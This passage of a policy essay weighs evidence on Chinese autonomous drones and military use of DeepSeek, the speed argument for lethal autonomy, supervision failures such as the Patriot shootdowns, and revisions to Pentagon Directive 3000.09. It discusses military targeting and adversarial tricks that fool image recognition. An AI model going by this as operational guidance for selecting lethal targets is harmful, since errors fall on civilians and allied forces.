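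DeepSeek is a Chinese company that makes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its models became popular with the PLA in 2025. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, a model from its rival Alibaba. The Jamestown Foundation's October 2025 analysis, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools in six months. The PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these documents are a tiny share of the total.

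Much of the known work aims to help people plan. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim, and the speed would help a commander only if the assessments were accurate.

Some of the work is closer to weapons. Beihang University, which is known for military aviation research, filed a patent in 2025 for using DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms that target other drones and light aircraft. Chinese researchers have also argued that an efficient model could run on board a drone, so it would keep working when jamming cuts the radio link. The Belfer Center described the same military need on the American side.

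But the researchers face a trade-off between a model's size and how deeply it reasons. According to the Jamestown Foundation, experts at a PLA academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous machines in the field. The more compact V3 model suits such machines better, but it reasons less deeply and sometimes gives unstable or risky advice, such as "over-aggressive target assignments". Other Chinese evaluators complained of varying delays, results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Even institutions that favour DeepSeek want safeguards that preserve human authority.

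The Jamestown analysis calls the adoption of DeepSeek "nascent". Patents can describe things that nobody has built, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products it read about existed. These documents are good evidence that Chinese engineers are trying to connect language models to weapons, but not that a language model has ever picked a target for one.

### The Blowfish

On 5 November 2019, US Defense Secretary Mark Esper told an AI conference that Chinese arms makers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including lethal strikes. This became one of the best-known claims about Chinese autonomous weapons, but people who repeated it tended to leave out the word "advertised".

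The word was missing from some headlines the same day. Inside Defense's *China exporting lethal, autonomous weapons to Middle East, Esper warns* (2019) used it in the text but not in the title. Defense One's *SecDef* (2019), whose full headline says China is exporting killer robots, shifts from one claim to another within the article. One sentence refers to drones that China "advertises as having lethal autonomy". The next says Esper acknowledged sales of drones "capable of taking life with little or no human oversight", which is a claim about what the drones can actually do.

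Esper didn't name a drone in the passage that reporters quoted. FlightGlobal's *DoD warns China exporting killer autonomous drones* said it was unclear which one he meant and that media reports had pointed to the Blowfish A2. Defense One gave the Blowfish A3 as its example. Both are small helicopter drones from Ziyan, a company in southern China.

The Blowfish is a real drone. Air Recognition's *MAKS 2019*, a trade report from a Russian air show, describes the A3 as a 38-kilogram electric helicopter that can carry 15 kilograms of weapons, such as small rockets, mortar shells or a machine gun. It also reports that forces in the United Arab Emirates were deploying the military version. This is at least some independent evidence for the drone and for an export customer. The report also says the A3 can fly in a swarm, but neither that ability nor its weapons establish that it can choose a target.

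UAS Vision's *China Negotiates Autonomous Gunships for Pakistan and Saudi Arabia* attributes the claim of autonomous attack to a statement by the company, Ziyan, that up to ten of its helicopters could "autonomously form up into a swarm" and make coordinated strikes. Forming up is navigation, and a coordinated strike could mean that ten drones attack one target that an operator has chosen.

Esper's sentence was accurate because Chinese companies did advertise such drones, but the evidence behind it was advertising, which earns the third grade. Five months later, *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) was more careful. It referred to Chinese weapons that their makers described or advertised as autonomous, and warned that outsiders would find it difficult to judge how sophisticated they were. In 2025 the Pentagon found that China's newest AI-equipped systems generally still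 needed an operator, which would be odd if China had been exporting fully autonomous attack drones in 2019.

### Drone production

China's strength in manufacturing is much better established than its progress in autonomy. According to the Department of Defense, China has supplied armed Caihong and Wing Loong drones to ten countries, including Algeria, Egypt, Serbia and Pakistan. It has also kept exporting military drone parts to Russia, especially microelectronics and small jet engines. Reuters reported that American officials described their plan to field thousands of drones as an attempt to counter China's advantage in numbers.

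Chinese manufacturers now put more emphasis on making weapons cheaply and in large quantities than they used to. Deng (2026), in *China's CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026*, reports that the makers of the CH series were to show two new low-cost drones designed for mass production.

A large drone fleet can win battles without autonomy, as long as it has enough pilots and their radio links keep working. It also gives the PLA a motive to automate, because an army with more drones than pilots needs each pilot to control several. A country that already has the drones could add autonomy later through a software update, far faster than it could build a fleet from nothing. American planners therefore have good reason to watch Chinese software closely. But having a large fleet doesn't mean that China has the software, and it doesn't make the software easier to write.

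The Pentagon reports that China recognises that some potential customers see its weapons as less reliable, and so offers them flexible payment terms. A buyer may accept an unreliable drone if it is cheap and a person is steering it, but unreliability matters more when the drone operates without a person steering.

### Combat experience, reliability and party control

China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and the Department of Defense reports that Chinese leaders are keenly aware of this. The lack of combat experience is a particular problem for autonomous weapons because machine learning needs examples. Software trained without data from real battlefields may fail when smoke, damage and decoys make everything look different from the exercises.

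Chinese specialists worry about this themselves. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) studied 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 in which Chinese officers, engineers and academics discussed obstacles to military AI. Some wrote that exercises lack the scale and intensity of war, and that simulations are slow and expensive. Experts at a naval academy complained that some military data exists only on paper. Others pointed out that even data from a real battle would be hard to label correctly because of the confusion and enemy attempts at deception.

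Several of the writers also called AI unreliable, unpredictable or hard to control, and some warned that it could not tell combatants from civilians or could start a war by mistake. They worried about keeping communications working in an intense war and about weak testing standards. Most thought the United States was ahead. These views make it harder to believe that the PLA is rushing ahead with no regard for safety, although most of the writers still wanted China to develop the technology.

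These articles are imperfect evidence. Many of the writers had no access to secret programmes, and Bresnick sometimes counted a recommendation as an admission of weakness, reasoning that Chinese experts can't safely criticise the PLA. The articles also predate today's language models, and the Pentagon reports that China narrowed the gap with the best American models in 2024. But the complaints about DeepSeek in 2025 were similar, so better models had not removed the worry about reliability by then.

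China is trying to learn from the war in Ukraine. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) describes its effort as the most systematic of any outside power, but limited because China isn't doing the fighting. Russian and Ukrainian engineers can change a drone's software after a failed attack and try again the next day, while Chinese engineers can learn about the failure only if someone reports it.

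It is less clear how the Communist Party's desire for control affects autonomous weapons. The PLA's main operational concept would use AI and a shared network to direct its forces under a centralised command. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in the PLA's newspaper considered drone warfare too fast for China's chain of command and pointed to Delta, a Ukrainian system that gives front-line units a shared picture of the battlefield. American analysts doubted the party would let officers make more decisions themselves. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, likewise thinks centralised decision-making may keep the PLA from making full use of AI that advises commanders.

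Party leaders who don't trust a captain to decide might not trust a drone either, or they might prefer the drone. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA sees AI advice as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, and party leaders may think software that headquarters has written and tested is safer than an officer's initiative. But headquarters can't call off a drone that is out of radio contact. Chinese defence leaders have publicly promised to keep humans in control of weapons, but outsiders can't check how that promise affects weapon designs. Predicting Chinese restraint from party politics is inference of the lowest grade, as is predicting a Chinese weapon from a research paper.

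### What secrecy might hide

One objection to this grading is that China hides its best weapons. The Reuters investigation published by NDTV notes that how China's newest weapons work and how widely the PLA has deployed them are state secrets. The lack of public evidence may therefore reflect Chinese censorship more than the capabilities of Chinese drones.

The lack of public evidence that China has fielded a weapon is stronger evidence that it hasn't if the weapon would be hard to hide. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that China has fielded a drone that hunts tanks by itself. If such a drone would have had a 30% chance of leaving good public evidence by now, finding none lowers the analyst's estimate to about 41%. If it would have had a 90% chance, the estimate falls to about 9%.

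A new type of aircraft is hard to hide once ordinary units have it, because satellites photograph airbases and soldiers post pictures. A software setting is easy to hide, since a drone that picks its own targets can look exactly like one that doesn't. The lack of evidence is therefore a fairly strong reason to doubt that China has large units of some unknown attack drone, but a weak reason to doubt that a known drone has a secret autonomous mode.

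China also has reasons to reveal what it can do. A weapon that nobody knows about can't deter the United States or attract customers. The PLA is surprisingly open about some sensitive projects, publicly requesting systems for making deepfakes and targeting satellites. Still, a government might keep quiet about a weapon that depends on surprise, and the Pentagon's public reports might omit anything that would expose its spies.

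Secrecy therefore gives American officials a reason to keep an open mind and fund intelligence, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence for a claimed weapon, because the public record would look the same if the programme didn't exist. Officials who have seen classified evidence of such a weapon could make a stronger case than anyone can make in public, but members of Congress and voters who haven't seen that evidence can't tell whether the officials have.

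### Claims and grades

Grades 1 and 2 count as demonstrated, and grades 3 and 4 as assumed.

| Claim about China | Best public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| It builds and exports armed drones | Deliveries to ten countries, listed by the Department of Defense | 1 |
| It has drones that hunt radars by themselves | Israel's sale of the Harpy in the 1990s | 1 |
| It can launch a drone swarm from a truck | Atlas on state television, March 2026 | 3 |
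| Its swarms can choose and attack targets | Patents, tenders and research on urban warfare | 4 |
| It has motherships for drone swarms | Aircraft and payload modules at the 2024 Zhuhai show | 3 |
| It has uncrewed jets to fly beside piloted ones | The September 2025 parade | 3 |
| Those jets can choose and attack targets | Makers' claims about future AI | 4 |
| It has armed robot dogs | State media images of drills | 3 |
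| The dogs can choose and attack targets | None found | None |
| Its newer loitering munitions can find tanks or ships unaided | The CM-502X on display, and requests for recognition software | 4 |
| It uses DeepSeek to select targets for weapons | Patents, papers and tenders | 4 |
| It exported fully autonomous attack drones in 2019 | Advertising by the makers, which Esper cited | 3 |

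## Will forces that keep humans in the decision lose to faster machines?

The second premise of the race argument, that autonomous weapons give a real military advantage, usually rests on speed. Robert Work, the Pentagon's second-ranking official under Presidents Obama and Trump, told the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, that nobody can keep up with war at machine speed, so "you've got to delegate to machines". *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* (Scharre, 2018) quotes Work asking in May 2016 how the United States should respond if rivals build "Terminators" that decide faster than people working with machines, "even if they're bad".

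In Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021), Work later applied the argument to China, which he described as ahead in several areas of AI. He predicted that the side with the best algorithms would have "a decisive advantage". Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, expects that the military advantages of lethal autonomy will become obvious to everyone and that some states will seize them regardless of ethical concerns (Kendall 2026, *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*).

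The strongest form of the argument is that a force can't choose to fight slowly, because its enemy sets the pace. A machine that makes more mistakes than a person could still win if the person never gets to shoot. This might happen because the person reacts too slowly, faces too many targets at once, or has lost radio contact with the weapon. These are separate problems, and removing the human is not the only remedy for each.

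### Seconds and approvals

A missile flying at Mach 2 covers about 680 metres per second. If a ship detects it 25 kilometres away, the crew have about 37 seconds before it hits. That is enough time for one careful decision, but the interceptor's flight to the missile would use some of it, and a second shot would use more if the first missed.

Close-range defences have far less time. The Phalanx, a gun on many American warships, starts tracking threats about two miles out, a distance that a Mach 2 missile covers in under five seconds. Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) describes armoured vehicles that intercept rocket-propelled grenades before the crew know about them. A grenade fired from 100 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in a third of a second, and people take about a quarter of a second just to react to something they see.

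People take longer to judge a target than to react to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for time-critical defences. It cites research suggesting that people understand almost nothing of a new situation in under three seconds and learn little more after about seven. Some of the research studied drivers in automated cars, so a soldier trying to tell a bomber from an airliner may need longer.

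Large numbers of attacking drones make the problem worse. Suppose a hundred drones approach a base at 30 metres per second and the defenders detect them 3 kilometres away, so the first drones arrive after 100 seconds. An operator who takes five seconds over each approval can approve shots at 20 of them in that time, and the other 80 get through. The operator could approve 33 at three seconds each, or 14 at seven seconds each.

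Five operators could clear all hundred if no two of them checked the same drone. But one operator could also make a single decision to let the defences shoot at every drone in that part of the sky. Michael Horowitz told Schneider that the Phalanx's operator does this when too many missiles are coming in, by switching on an algorithm that fires at them automatically. American ships with the Aegis combat system have a similar setting called Auto-Special.

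The arithmetic is therefore a strong argument for supervised autonomy over making a person approve every defensive shot. American policy already allows supervised autonomy, and the directive exempts many such defences from senior review. The argument doesn't depend on Chinese autonomous weapons, since an ordinary missile is fast enough to cause the problem.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gives two hypothetical defensive examples in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In one, there are 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. In the other, a laser shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. The laser fits the directive's exemption as long as someone supervises it. The directive wouldn't forbid the missile defence but might require senior review, because Michael has in mind an interceptor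 in space, not a weapon guarding one base. The Cipher Brief reports that he told an audience the interceptor could hit the missile before it separates into decoys and several warheads.

Michael was arguing against Anthropic's terms of use, not the directive. Anthropic offered exceptions for both examples, but he replied that he couldn't predict everything the military would need over the next 20 years. His reply is a reason to avoid a fixed list of permitted uses, but the directive has no such list.

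### Time to choose a target

An attacker usually has more time than a defender, because the attacker decides when to begin. A drone that flies at 30 metres per second takes about 11 minutes to travel 20 kilometres. If scouts have already found the targets, one operator spending five seconds on each could approve a hundred in just over eight minutes, before the first drone arrives. This works only if the drones can fly themselves and the radio links keep working.

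Most of the labour in a drone attack goes into jobs other than approving it. According to CSIS, a typical Russian or Ukrainian strike with a single drone on one target needs three to six people: a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosives, and a commander to approve the attack. At that rate, a hundred simultaneous strikes would occupy 300 to 600 people. Automating the flying would free most of them and still leave the choice of target to a person.

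But some targets are exposed only briefly. A missile launcher may come out of a tunnel, fire and hide again within minutes. Suppose sensors pick up 100 objects in an area, of which 30 are launchers and 70 are decoys or wrecks. A mediocre machine attacks 80% of the launchers and 20% of the rest, so it destroys 24 launchers and wastes 14 shots. A careful operator makes no mistakes but needs five seconds per object. If the launchers stay in view for only 100 seconds, the operator checks 20 objects and finds about six launchers. The machine destroys four times as many, which is what Work feared from fast machines that decide badly.

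If the launchers stay for 500 seconds, the operator finds all 30 and wastes nothing. The machine can also flag 38 objects for the operator, who checks them in 190 seconds, finding 24 launchers and rejecting all the decoys. So the advantage of leaving people out depends on how long the targets stay in view and what the machine's 14 mistakes hit. In a desert the mistakes may waste only ammunition, but in a town some could hit buses.

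### Software in the cockpit

The best-known contest between a human fighter pilot and a machine took place in a flight simulator in August 2020. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited eight teams to train AI pilots for one-on-one dogfights in simulated F-16s. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) explains that the organisers built practice opponents of increasing skill. The simplest flew straight ahead, and the best had learned by trial and error against earlier versions of itself.

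Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the tournament. Its software then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that the pilot had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. If the two had been evenly matched, the software would have had only about a 3% chance of winning all five fights, so luck is a poor explanation.

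However, the simulator, which DARPA's own programme manager called a "limited environment", left out much of what makes air combat difficult. The software had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in a real battle, as one of the event's hosts pointed out in Aviation Today (2020). The pilot's virtual-reality headset was meant to display the same information, which made the contest fairer but also meant that neither side had to find or identify the enemy.

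DARPA next tried AI pilots in a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. Early flights differed somewhat from the simulations, which DARPA (2023) said was to be expected. The X-62A made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and the series ended with mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a person. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour and passes within 2,000 feet. The safety pilots on board never had to take over. Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of software that the aircraft needed to fly safely, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

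Officials did not disclose who won, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). They also said there was not yet a way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. By the standard applied to Chinese weapons, the United States has demonstrated that software can fly a fighter safely close to another jet, but not that it can beat a human pilot in the air. The software that won in the simulator had a further advantage, because its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, as The Washington Times (2024) notes.

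In August 2026 the Air Force and Lockheed Martin announced that AI had flown the X-62A through 27 intercepts in eight flights, using data from a real infrared sensor (D'Urso 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The aircraft guided itself into position against a T-38 training jet (Ryan 2026, *AI Flies X-62A VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). These flights are better evidence than a simulation with perfect information, but getting into position to attack an aircraft is a different skill from judging whether it is hostile.

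Even if AI pilots won every dogfight, that wouldn't show that machines should choose whom to fight. A person could select an enemy aircraft and let the software fly the dogfight, which would count as semi-autonomous under the directive. The Air Force is testing a similar division of work. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave high-level instructions to an uncrewed combat jet in flight, as Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*.

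### When the radio link fails

Losing the radio link is a bigger problem for attackers than reaction time, because an operator who can't reach a drone can't approve a strike, however much time there is. The best evidence comes from Ukraine, where CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. CSIS calls their dependence on a continuous link their one critical weakness. Jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut the link, after which most drones crash or drift off course.

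One remedy for jamming is a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone for several kilometres, though it can be cut. Another is terminal guidance, in which software takes over for the last part of the flight. Horowitz told Schneider that some Ukrainian drones can continue to the target if jamming breaks the link in the last kilometre, and he considers this absolutely necessary for armies that face heavy jamming.

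A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers the last kilometre in about 33 seconds. If its software only keeps following a vehicle the operator already chose, the drone is still semi-autonomous, like the Switchblade 600.

Wider jamming is harder to deal with. If it covers a whole 20-kilometre flight, the drone is out of contact for 11 minutes. A tank travelling at 10 metres per second could by then be more than six kilometres from where scouts saw it. The drone can still attack a bridge or a building at known coordinates, but it has to search for the tank and decide whether it has found the right one. The Belfer Center expects this situation around Taiwan. It is also the best argument for letting a weapon choose its own targets.

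It is less clear how well such weapons work. CSIS says that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are now routine in Ukraine, and that Russia's V2U drone has come closest to full autonomy, but it gives no figures for how often these drones hit the right target after losing contact. The war shows that drones need to cope with jamming and that both sides use software to meet part of that need, but it doesn't yet show that drones that choose their own targets do better than drones that people aim before the link fails.

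### Targets among civilians

A missile heading for a ship at twice the speed of sound is almost certainly hostile, but a person in a street is much harder to judge. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but opposes them in close ground combat. Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, points out that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

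The laws of war require this judgement. Soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians and weigh an attack's expected civilian harm against its military advantage. Human Rights Watch (2016) doubts that machines will manage either, particularly where fighters disguise themselves.

People also make mistakes. In 2009, after radio intercepts and reports from snipers and machine-gunners seemed to agree, Ramos authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two other Rangers. He thinks AI that compared the reports might have found a contradiction, so he wants machines to advise the people who decide. Horowitz goes further and finds the ethical arguments against a weapon unpersuasive if it is under responsible human command and hits its intended target more reliably than a tired 18-year-old. Kendall would let machines make lethal decisions but suggests holding them to a stricter standard on civilian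 deaths than armies meet today and making designers, testers and commanders legally responsible for the results.

Horowitz's reply holds only if the machine is more reliable where the army uses it. Image recognition can work well on familiar pictures and fail without warning on others. Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects in aerial images, had been trained mainly on pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, it was little use when the Pentagon tried to track refugees in Ukraine, until engineers added satellite images of the country.

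An enemy can also cause such failures on purpose. In a 2018 test that the Center for Public Integrity describes, small stickers on stop signs made image-recognition systems miss the signs 85% of the time. Recognition software has improved since then, and people fall for decoys too. But a hundred drones with the same software may all fall for the same trick, which probably wouldn't happen with a hundred soldiers.

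A machine could still outperform soldiers in a city one day. To show that it did, an army would have to compare its mistakes with those of soldiers in similar streets. Missile defence and dogfights can't provide that comparison because they involve few or no civilians.

### Supervisors who don't decide

Accidents have happened under supervised autonomy even in air defence, where the case for it is strongest. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Americans for Responsible Innovation, drawing on John Hawley's study of the Patriot's automation, reports that the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds between detecting the aircraft and hitting it.

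After the Tornado incident, the Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could fire only after someone took a deliberate step. In the second incident, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare. The Patriot had already identified a target, so it fired automatically once the launchers were ready. The officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot in the rush, and so took the deliberate step without deciding to shoot anything down.

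These deaths are evidence about human supervision under pressure, not about machine learning, because the Patriot used older software that followed fixed rules. People tend to trust a machine more than its reliability justifies, which psychologists call automation bias, and the tendency gets stronger when they have less time. A five-second delay doesn't help much if the operator simply accepts what the screen shows.

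One reply is that crews without automation would lose more people to missiles than automation kills by mistake. That may well be true when a missile is seconds away. Training, clear displays and realistic tests with friendly aircraft in the sky are still worth paying for, because they can reduce mistakes without slowing the weapon down.

Horowitz worries more about senior commanders who rely on AI to tell them what to attack. The 2026 American campaign against Iran is a large-scale example. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Early in the war, American forces also hit a girls' school in Minab that their data listed as a military site, reportedly because the data was out of date.

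These were not autonomous weapons in the directive's sense. People approved the strikes, and a defence official told NOTUS that humans are always in the loop for critical operational decisions. It is unclear whether AI helped choose the school.

The campaign complicates both sides' arguments. A military that kept people in the decision still attacked at a very high rate, so human approval doesn't have to make a force slow. If 20 people had divided the strikes evenly, each could have spent almost half an hour per strike. But approval didn't protect the school. Someone who studies an outdated record for half an hour will still think the building is a barracks unless they check the record against a newer source, such as a recent satellite image.

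Witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Time to decide helps only if the person can use it to get information the machine doesn't have.

### Fighting faster than leaders can follow

Speed may also escalate a war by accident. If two drone fleets each return fire within a second, they could exchange 600 shots in the ten minutes it takes to brief a president. Neither government would have chosen that battle, though every drone might have followed its instructions correctly.

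RAND, an American research institute, described a wargame about this danger in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players represented the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas in a future where all five relied heavily on autonomous weapons. The weapons' speed led to escalation that nobody had intended. Players also used different levels of autonomy to signal their resolve, which gave them a reason to take people out of decisions during a crisis. A wargame can show how a war might spread, but it can't show how likely that is, because the players know that nobody will die.

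Another problem, Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview, is that nobody has a good answer to how leaders would end a war fought at superhuman speed. The interview also covered Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose computer reported five American missiles in 1983. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and correctly judged it a false alarm. He had time to use knowledge that the warning system lacked. His case illustrates how time to think can help in a crisis, though one good decision doesn't prove that people generally do better than machines.

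Supporters of autonomy can reply that slowness is dangerous too. A navy that loses its ships in the first minute may escalate out of desperation, while a defence that works gives leaders time to think. This argument is persuasive for weapons that destroy incoming missiles, since stopping a missile rarely gives the other side a new reason to attack. It is less persuasive for weapons that automatically strike back at the ship or base that fired, because the strike may kill people and the machine may have identified the wrong attacker.

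A military can let its defences fire at machine speed while a person chooses what to attack in return. This partly answers Work's question about rivals with fast but bad machines, because the military can limit the damage from their first shots without copying their mistakes. It would not help a drone that is hunting tanks behind heavy jamming and can't reach the person who should choose its target.

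## Has competition with China changed the Pentagon's human-judgment rule?

Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials must twice approve a drone that hunts tanks by itself behind heavy jamming, so the directive is an obvious target for anyone who fears that China will field such drones first. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days. There appears to be no public report of an update, so the January 2023 text remains the latest public version. Meanwhile, committees in both houses of Congress have drafted legislation that would add to the directive's requirements.

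### The 2023 revision

Before 2023, people often misread the directive as a ban on autonomous weapons, apparently including some at the Pentagon. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the revision, wanted the new wording to ensure "a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon" of the policy.

Misreading the directive could do harm inside the Pentagon. An officer who believes that it bans autonomous weapons won't propose one, and nobody will know which weapon the armed forces went without. But the remedy is a clearer text and better training, which the officer would need just as much if China had no drones.

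Competition with China doesn't explain the timing of the revision either. The Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and it first issued this one in November 2012. Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz attributed the release to "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" and called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision did not radically change the policy, but regretted this, partly because officials could still waive some senior reviews.

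A deadline can explain when officials revised the directive, but not which changes they made. They tightened some rules, such as the limit on the area where a weapon can attack, and loosened others. The new exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles suits a military that expects to operate many such vehicles, and China is one of the main reasons the Pentagon wants them. Competition may therefore have influenced some details, but it did not lower the basic standard, because the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" did not change.

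### Hegseth's memo and Trump's order

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo urging the armed forces to adopt AI faster and become "AI-first" in all their components, NOTUS reports. The memo didn't replace the directive, which was still in force when Trump ordered an update five months later, but it could affect how officials apply it. The Pentagon has never specified what level of human judgment is "appropriate", and the reviewers are senior officials in Hegseth's department. If they think he cares most about speed, they may approve a weapon that their predecessors would have sent back under the same policy.

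Trump gave his order in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June and which sets AI policy for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He says "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed AI adoption while America's competitors kept developing and deploying autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties".

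This is the beginning of a race argument, but Trump gives no evidence for it. He doesn't name China, any other country, or an example of a weapon. His sentence covers intelligence as well as military uses, so someone could defend it by pointing to mass surveillance, which is unrelated to who chooses a weapon's targets.

On weapons, the public evidence fits Russia better than China. Just Security notes that Russia's V2U drone can reportedly select and attack targets by itself. The Pentagon had told Congress only six months earlier that China's AI-equipped systems generally still depended on people. Trump may have seen classified evidence of something more advanced, but the memorandum doesn't mention any. It does order the intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI that threatens the United States, including how other governments use and regulate it.

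Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't justify the United States supervising its own weapons less, and Trump doesn't argue that it would. He requires the AI that agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and he requires them to test it, but he also tells them to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The updated directive has to be consistent with both instructions. The memorandum doesn't say which barriers are unnecessary, so officials could cite it either to abolish the senior review or to keep it.

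The demand for control could even make the directive stricter if it is read literally. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its radio link, yet the 2023 directive allows such a drone to choose its own targets if senior officials approve it. The Pentagon could avoid the conflict by reading the definition more loosely, for example by accepting that engineers check the results after each flight and correct the software before the next.

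Parts of the memorandum have little to do with foreign rivals. Trump wants the update to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and he wants contracts to stop companies from switching off AI that troops depend on. He signed the memorandum about three months after the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic over how its models could be used.

The order also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. CSIS points out that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle tied to changes in technology. More than ten years passed between the first two versions. The annual review will give people who cite China to argue for looser rules, as well as people who want stricter ones, a regular chance to ask for changes.

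Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, gave NOTUS a reason to revise the policy often, which is that he expects any policy on military AI to be out of date within six months. He also said that "you have to include in that discussion what the adversaries are doing", because American forces will have to respond to their new capabilities. This is a mild version of the race argument, because Rounds didn't name China or ask for less human control. An adversary's new weapon could justify a stricter rule as easily as a looser one. If China learned to fool a common type of image-recognition software, for instance, the Pentagon would want more testing of weapons that use it.

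Horowitz told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had drafted the 2023 version to adapt to new technologies. The directive applies to any weapon that selects and engages targets, whatever software it uses, so better algorithms don't automatically make it obsolete. He said he wasn't very concerned about the update, because he trusts the armed forces to put reliability first in the weapons they deploy.

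Others used the threat from adversaries to argue for caution. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat who fought in the Marine Corps, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump's order. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) made the letter public. Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead American weapons to hit American troops, allies or civilians in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then restrict the use of their bases and airspace. Gallego (2026) argued that this gives adversaries a motive to trick "hastily fielded systems" into causing such an incident.

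That would be a serious danger in the western Pacific, where American aircraft rely on bases in allied countries. China might do more damage by making one American drone attack the wrong people than by shooting down a hundred. But China's having a motive to do this doesn't mean it can, so Gallego's warning, like many claims about Chinese drones, rests on inference.

### An update due in September

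Trump's deadline for the update expired on 3 September 2026. There appears to have been no public report between then and early December that the Pentagon issued the update or missed the deadline. The memorandum doesn't require officials to publish the update, so they could have finished it without announcing it, although the Pentagon did publish the 2012 and 2023 versions. Until a new version is public, nobody outside the government can show that competition with China has changed the rule.

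When the Pentagon updates the rule, a small change of wording could matter more than the new version's language on human judgment. If the update dropped the word "particular" from its examples of a specific target group, an operator might again be able to "select" every tank of one model, and a drone sent to destroy those tanks would not need senior review. The Pentagon could exempt far more weapons from that review while keeping the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment."

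Just Security, by contrast, wants the update to explain how tightly an operator must define a target group. It also asks how the Pentagon's categories apply to AI that helps plan an attack but doesn't fire anything. CSIS would update the definition of an autonomous weapon to treat the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Both have good reasons to want a revision regardless of what China is doing.

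### Proposals in Congress

The 2026 defence act, an annual law that sets policy for the armed forces, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when officials waive a senior review. Congress considered much broader rules for the 2027 act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version in June. It would put the human-judgment standard and the review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish them by itself (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

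The committee's text would also require weapons to let people supervise them, intervene and stop them, and to keep records of how they selected their targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses in a central database. The text would put the directive's most disputed phrase into law, but NOTUS notes that the committee doesn't spell out what human judgment would look like.

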